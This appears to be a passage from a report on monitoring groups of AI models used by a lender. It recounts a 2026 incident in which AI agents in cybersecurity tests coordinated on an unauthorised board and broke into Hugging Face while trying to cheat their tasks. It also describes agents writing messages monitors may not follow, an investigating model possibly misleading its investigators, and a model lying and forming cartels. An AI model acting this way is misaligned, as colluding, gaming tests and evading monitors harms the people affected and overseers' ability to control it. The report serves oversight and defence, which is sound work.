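The mixed world is the most relevant to separately tuned models, but there is little to compare. Its agents developed a shared vocabulary, as agents in the single-model worlds did. Agents in the mixed world used "cold read", meaning an independent check, 1,472 times, while agents in the Claude world used "name-first", meaning to take responsibility for a claim, 1,065 times. Different training didn't stop the mixed world's agents from adopting a common term. It's unclear whether their messages were harder or easier to follow than those of a single-model group.

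Some habits didn't converge. Qwen and DeepSeek agents used the bank most and saved most cautiously in their own worlds, and they kept doing so in the mixed world. This suggests that models may pick up each other's words more readily than each other's inclinations. The evidence is thin, though, because the mixed world had only one or two agents from most of the models, if all seven were present.

### Coordination in the Hugging Face incident

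In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

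METR attributes about 95% of the attack's agents to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the research model as the main driver and calls it comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. These descriptions don't establish whether the two models share a base.

The agents organised themselves quickly. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They adopted names, ways of marking replies, and words such as "hold" and "veto" for managing shared work. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to it.

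New conventions didn't always catch on at once. The first personal mailbox, set up on July 9, never received a message. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, set up its own and told others how to use it, and the idea spread. The conventions also failed at times. One agent proposed a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

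METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. If so, copies can communicate in ways that are hard for an outside monitor to follow, even if the copies haven't agreed on a code. A monitor built on the same model might understand the messages better, but it could also share the agents' faults.

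The case shows that agents can form a large working group within days, without a person assigning roles. It is much weaker evidence about separately tuned models, because nearly all the agents were copies of one model and there was no evenly mixed group for comparison. METR's main set of transcripts from the board contains 1,074 by the research model and 122 by GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore supplied about 10% of those agents, but only about 5% of the agents in the attack. It may have had a weaker tendency to join, or its agents may have started at different times or had different tasks.

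The research model's training may have made it unusually ready to cooperate. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, the training aimed to advance persistence and "multiagent collaboration". OpenAI also found evidence that earlier training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

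The agents that used the board weren't typical either. Most of OpenAI's agents never used it, and those that did usually had an impossible task and were already looking for a way to cheat. OpenAI had also reduced the models' safeguards for the tests. A group of loan models in ordinary use would have less reason to behave like this, so the lender can't use the incident to estimate how likely such coordination is.

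METR's analysis is also limited by its reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to it. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The descriptions of what agents intended depend more on its judgement than the counts of agents and messages do.

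### Lessons from the Cooperative AI Foundation

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, draws four lessons from the Hugging Face incident and two others. One is that safety often doesn't carry over from individual agents to a group. Checking each agent's transcript separately can miss harm that several agents each contribute to, so the lender's monitor has to follow a whole loan from the customer's question to the finished letter.

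Anderson also warns that copies of a model may misbehave at the same time. A model can behave well in most situations but badly in one, and every copy in that situation may then make the same choice. During the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board joined in. Anderson recommends that a monitor always run on a different model from the agents it watches, ideally one from another family. This should help the lender, but the lender still needs human checks because models from different families share some errors.

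His third lesson, that rogue groups will tend to have more ambitious goals than single agents, has weaker support. He reasons that an agent with an ambitious goal needs more help and so has more reason to recruit others. But the agents in the Hugging Face incident pursued only the modest goal of passing their tests, and he acknowledges that the evidence is mixed.

Training agents to cooperate may make them more likely to join in something harmful, while training them to resist manipulation may make them hostile. Anderson cites a simulated business in which Claude, after being trained to withstand hostile agents, lied, formed cartels and refused to pay refunds. The lender faces a smaller version of this tradeoff when it decides how readily the solver should defer to the critic.

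Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to Anderson, but his essay includes some evidence against its more worrying claims. He cites Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), who found that the spread of misaligned ideas between agents was currently easy to limit. Anderson thinks their experiment may not have reproduced the kinds of ideas that would spread in a real group. He also accepts that agents on the OpenAI board may have been easy to persuade because they were already misbehaving. Given both points, it is unclear how much the group changed its members and how much it just brought similar ones together.

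### What to record

For monitoring, the lender can extend the record it already keeps of its teacher models to every member of the group. This record of each model's lineage might look like this:

| Model | Base | Tuning data | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver 3 | Base A | Loan problems with known totals | None |
| Critic 5 | Base B | Workings in which people marked errors | None |
| Writer 4 | Base A | Staff letters and 5,000 worked solutions | Solver 3 |

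Suppose someone discovers that Solver 3 plays down fees. The record shows that Writer 4 learned from the solver and shares its base. Replacing the solver won't be enough, since the writer may still have the habit. Critic 5 has neither connection, so it's the better choice for an automated check of old letters. If a supplier won't name a model's base, the lender should write "unknown" and not assume that the base is different.

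The lender should also log every message with its sender, recipient and time, the version of each model, and any action that followed. The actions matter because a strange phrase may make sense only from what the recipient did next. The log also has to cover shared files and memory. It will contain customers' details, so the lender needs to restrict access and decide how long to keep it.

### What to watch

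The simplest check is to count the messages between each pair of models and compare them with the planned connections. If a solver model should send its work only to the critic, a direct message to the writer needs an explanation. A pair that suddenly exchanges five times as many messages as usual may be stuck in a disagreement or doing work that belongs to another model.

To detect changes in vocabulary, the lender can have an outside model, which never takes part in the group, measure how predictable the messages are. For $n$ tokens, the average surprise in bits is

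$$S = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q(w_i \mid w_{<i}),$$

where $q$ is the probability that the outside model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If $S$ rises from 3 to 4, the typical probability has halved, from 1 in 8 to 1 in 16. A new type of loan could cause this too, so the measure only shows when someone should look more closely.

A person can then read 100 messages and predict what each recipient did, without seeing the log of actions. If the predictions are right for 95 messages in the first month but only 70 in the fourth, the lender should find the phrases that caused the mistakes and either add them to a glossary or instruct the models to write them out in full. This test measures whether people can follow the work, which is more useful than asking another language model whether the text looks clear.

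The lender should be careful about using these scores as training rewards. Anderson warns that if bad behaviour earns a high reward, adding a language-model grader to penalise it may teach models to hide it better. A low surprise score could likewise mean the solver has learned to write familiar sentences that leave out what matters.

Agreement between members is also easy to misread. Suppose the solver gets 90% of loans right, and the critic accepts every correct answer and a fifth of the wrong ones. The critic then accepts 92% of answers. Some months later it accepts 98%. The change could have either of these causes:

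| Explanation | Solver's accuracy | Wrong answers the critic accepts | Loans that pass with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver has improved | 97.5% | 20% | 0.5% |
| The critic has become lax | 90% | 80% | 8% |

Both groups have the same acceptance rate, but one sends out 16 times as many errors as the other. To tell them apart, the lender can mix solutions with known mistakes into the critic's work each week, using a copy of the system so that these solutions never reach a customer. The lender should also have a person check a random sample of accepted loans, because the critic may notice artificial mistakes more easily than real ones.

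### When a new critic changes the solver

A model's behaviour can change because another model in the group has changed. Suppose the solver keeps notes on the critic's 50 latest objections and reads them before each loan. The old critic often objects when a working leaves out a fee, so many of the notes are about fees. With these notes, 90% of the solver's first drafts list the fee. When a draft leaves it out, the old critic gets the fee added 80% of the time.

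The critic's supplier then releases a version that finds more arithmetic errors. Its tuning data contained few loans with fees, and it gets the solver to restore a missing fee only 10% of the time. Over two weeks, objections about arithmetic replace the old reminders in the solver's notes. The share of first drafts that list the fee falls to 40%, although nobody has changed the solver's weights.

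The lender can see what happened by running the same loans with each critic and each set of notes:

| Critic | Solver's notes | Drafts that list the fee | Final workings that list the fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Before the update | 90% | 98% |
| New | Before the update | 90% | 91% |
| New | Two weeks later | 40% | 46% |
| Old | Two weeks later | 40% | 88% |

A test on the day of the update would compare the first two rows. With 50 loans, the lender would expect about one missing fee with the old critic and four or five with the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. The much larger drop comes later, and if the lender then tests the solver alone with its original notes, it will find nothing wrong.

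Going back to the old critic at first raises the final figure only to 88%, because the solver is still reading the newer notes. To fix the problem, the lender has to either restore the earlier notes too or wait for the old critic's objections to fill the notes again.

Before updating a model in the group, the lender should save the group's memory and keep the previous version of the model. It can first give the updated group a tenth of the loans and a separate set of notes, while the old group handles the rest. Comparing the two groups after a day, a week and a month helps the lender avoid mistaking changes that affect both, such as a new loan product, for effects of the update. If the solver also trains on the critic's scores, the lender has to save the solver's weights too, because the new critic may change them as well as the notes.

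### Responsibility across developers

When several companies supply the models, each may be able to show that its own product works. In this example, the critic's supplier could prove that the new version is better at arithmetic, and the solver's developer could prove that it had not changed the solver. The fault lies in how the two models work together, and only the lender can see both. The lender should therefore take responsibility for the finished letters and put a named person in charge of the whole group of models, with the authority to stop it.

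Under the EU's AI Act, too, a company that builds an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is generally that system's provider, even if others supplied the models. For high-risk systems, which include most software for judging whether a person is creditworthy, the Act calls for written agreements between the provider and its suppliers about information and technical help. A group of models that only explains existing loans may fall outside that category, but the lender would still benefit from such agreements.

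The lender's contracts with suppliers should require notice of any change to a model and enough time with the old version to compare the two. They should also require suppliers to disclose the model's lineage and help investigate failures. A customer's own assistant is harder to deal with, because the lender has no contract with its developer. The lender can still record what the assistant sent, limit what its messages can trigger, and have a person contact the customer to confirm any change to the loan.

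Investigating a failure could be difficult even with good contracts. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI owned both models and held the transcripts, but METR's investigators still needed six days at OpenAI's offices and about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis. If the models had belonged to different companies, each might have held only part of the evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers. The lender and its suppliers should agree in advance who would share which logs.

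### What developers must disclose about synthetic data

Public disclosures can help fill in a lineage record, though they leave large gaps. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of each model's training data, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty applies to models released in the EU since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

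In the template's section on synthetic data, the provider must state whether it created such data, or had someone create it, to train the model. If so, it must give the type of data, such as text or images, and name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it. It must also give some information about other models it used, including its own unreleased ones. A lender could learn from this that two models had the same teacher. But the template doesn't require the provider to disclose the individual examples, the teacher's system prompt or any tests for hidden traits.

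The section also covers only data that the provider deliberately generated. Web pages that another model wrote belong with the data collected from the web, so the template can't provide much information about unplanned recursive training.

The requirement usually doesn't apply to small fine-tuning jobs. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so an 8-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens took about $7 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and the threshold for modifying it is about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$. Fine-tuning it with three passes over 5,000 solutions of 500 tokens each would take about $4 \times 10^{17}$ operations, which is below the threshold by a factor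 of more than half a million.

California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, is broader in one respect, because it can cover fine-tuned versions that developers offer to the public. It requires developers to disclose whether they used synthetic data generation, but not to name the teacher model.

A lender that buys a specialist from a small supplier may therefore find no public record of the text that shaped the model's behavior. It should ask the supplier for the details its own lineage record requires. If the supplier can't provide them, the lender should test the specialist as though it might share a teacher with the other models in the group.
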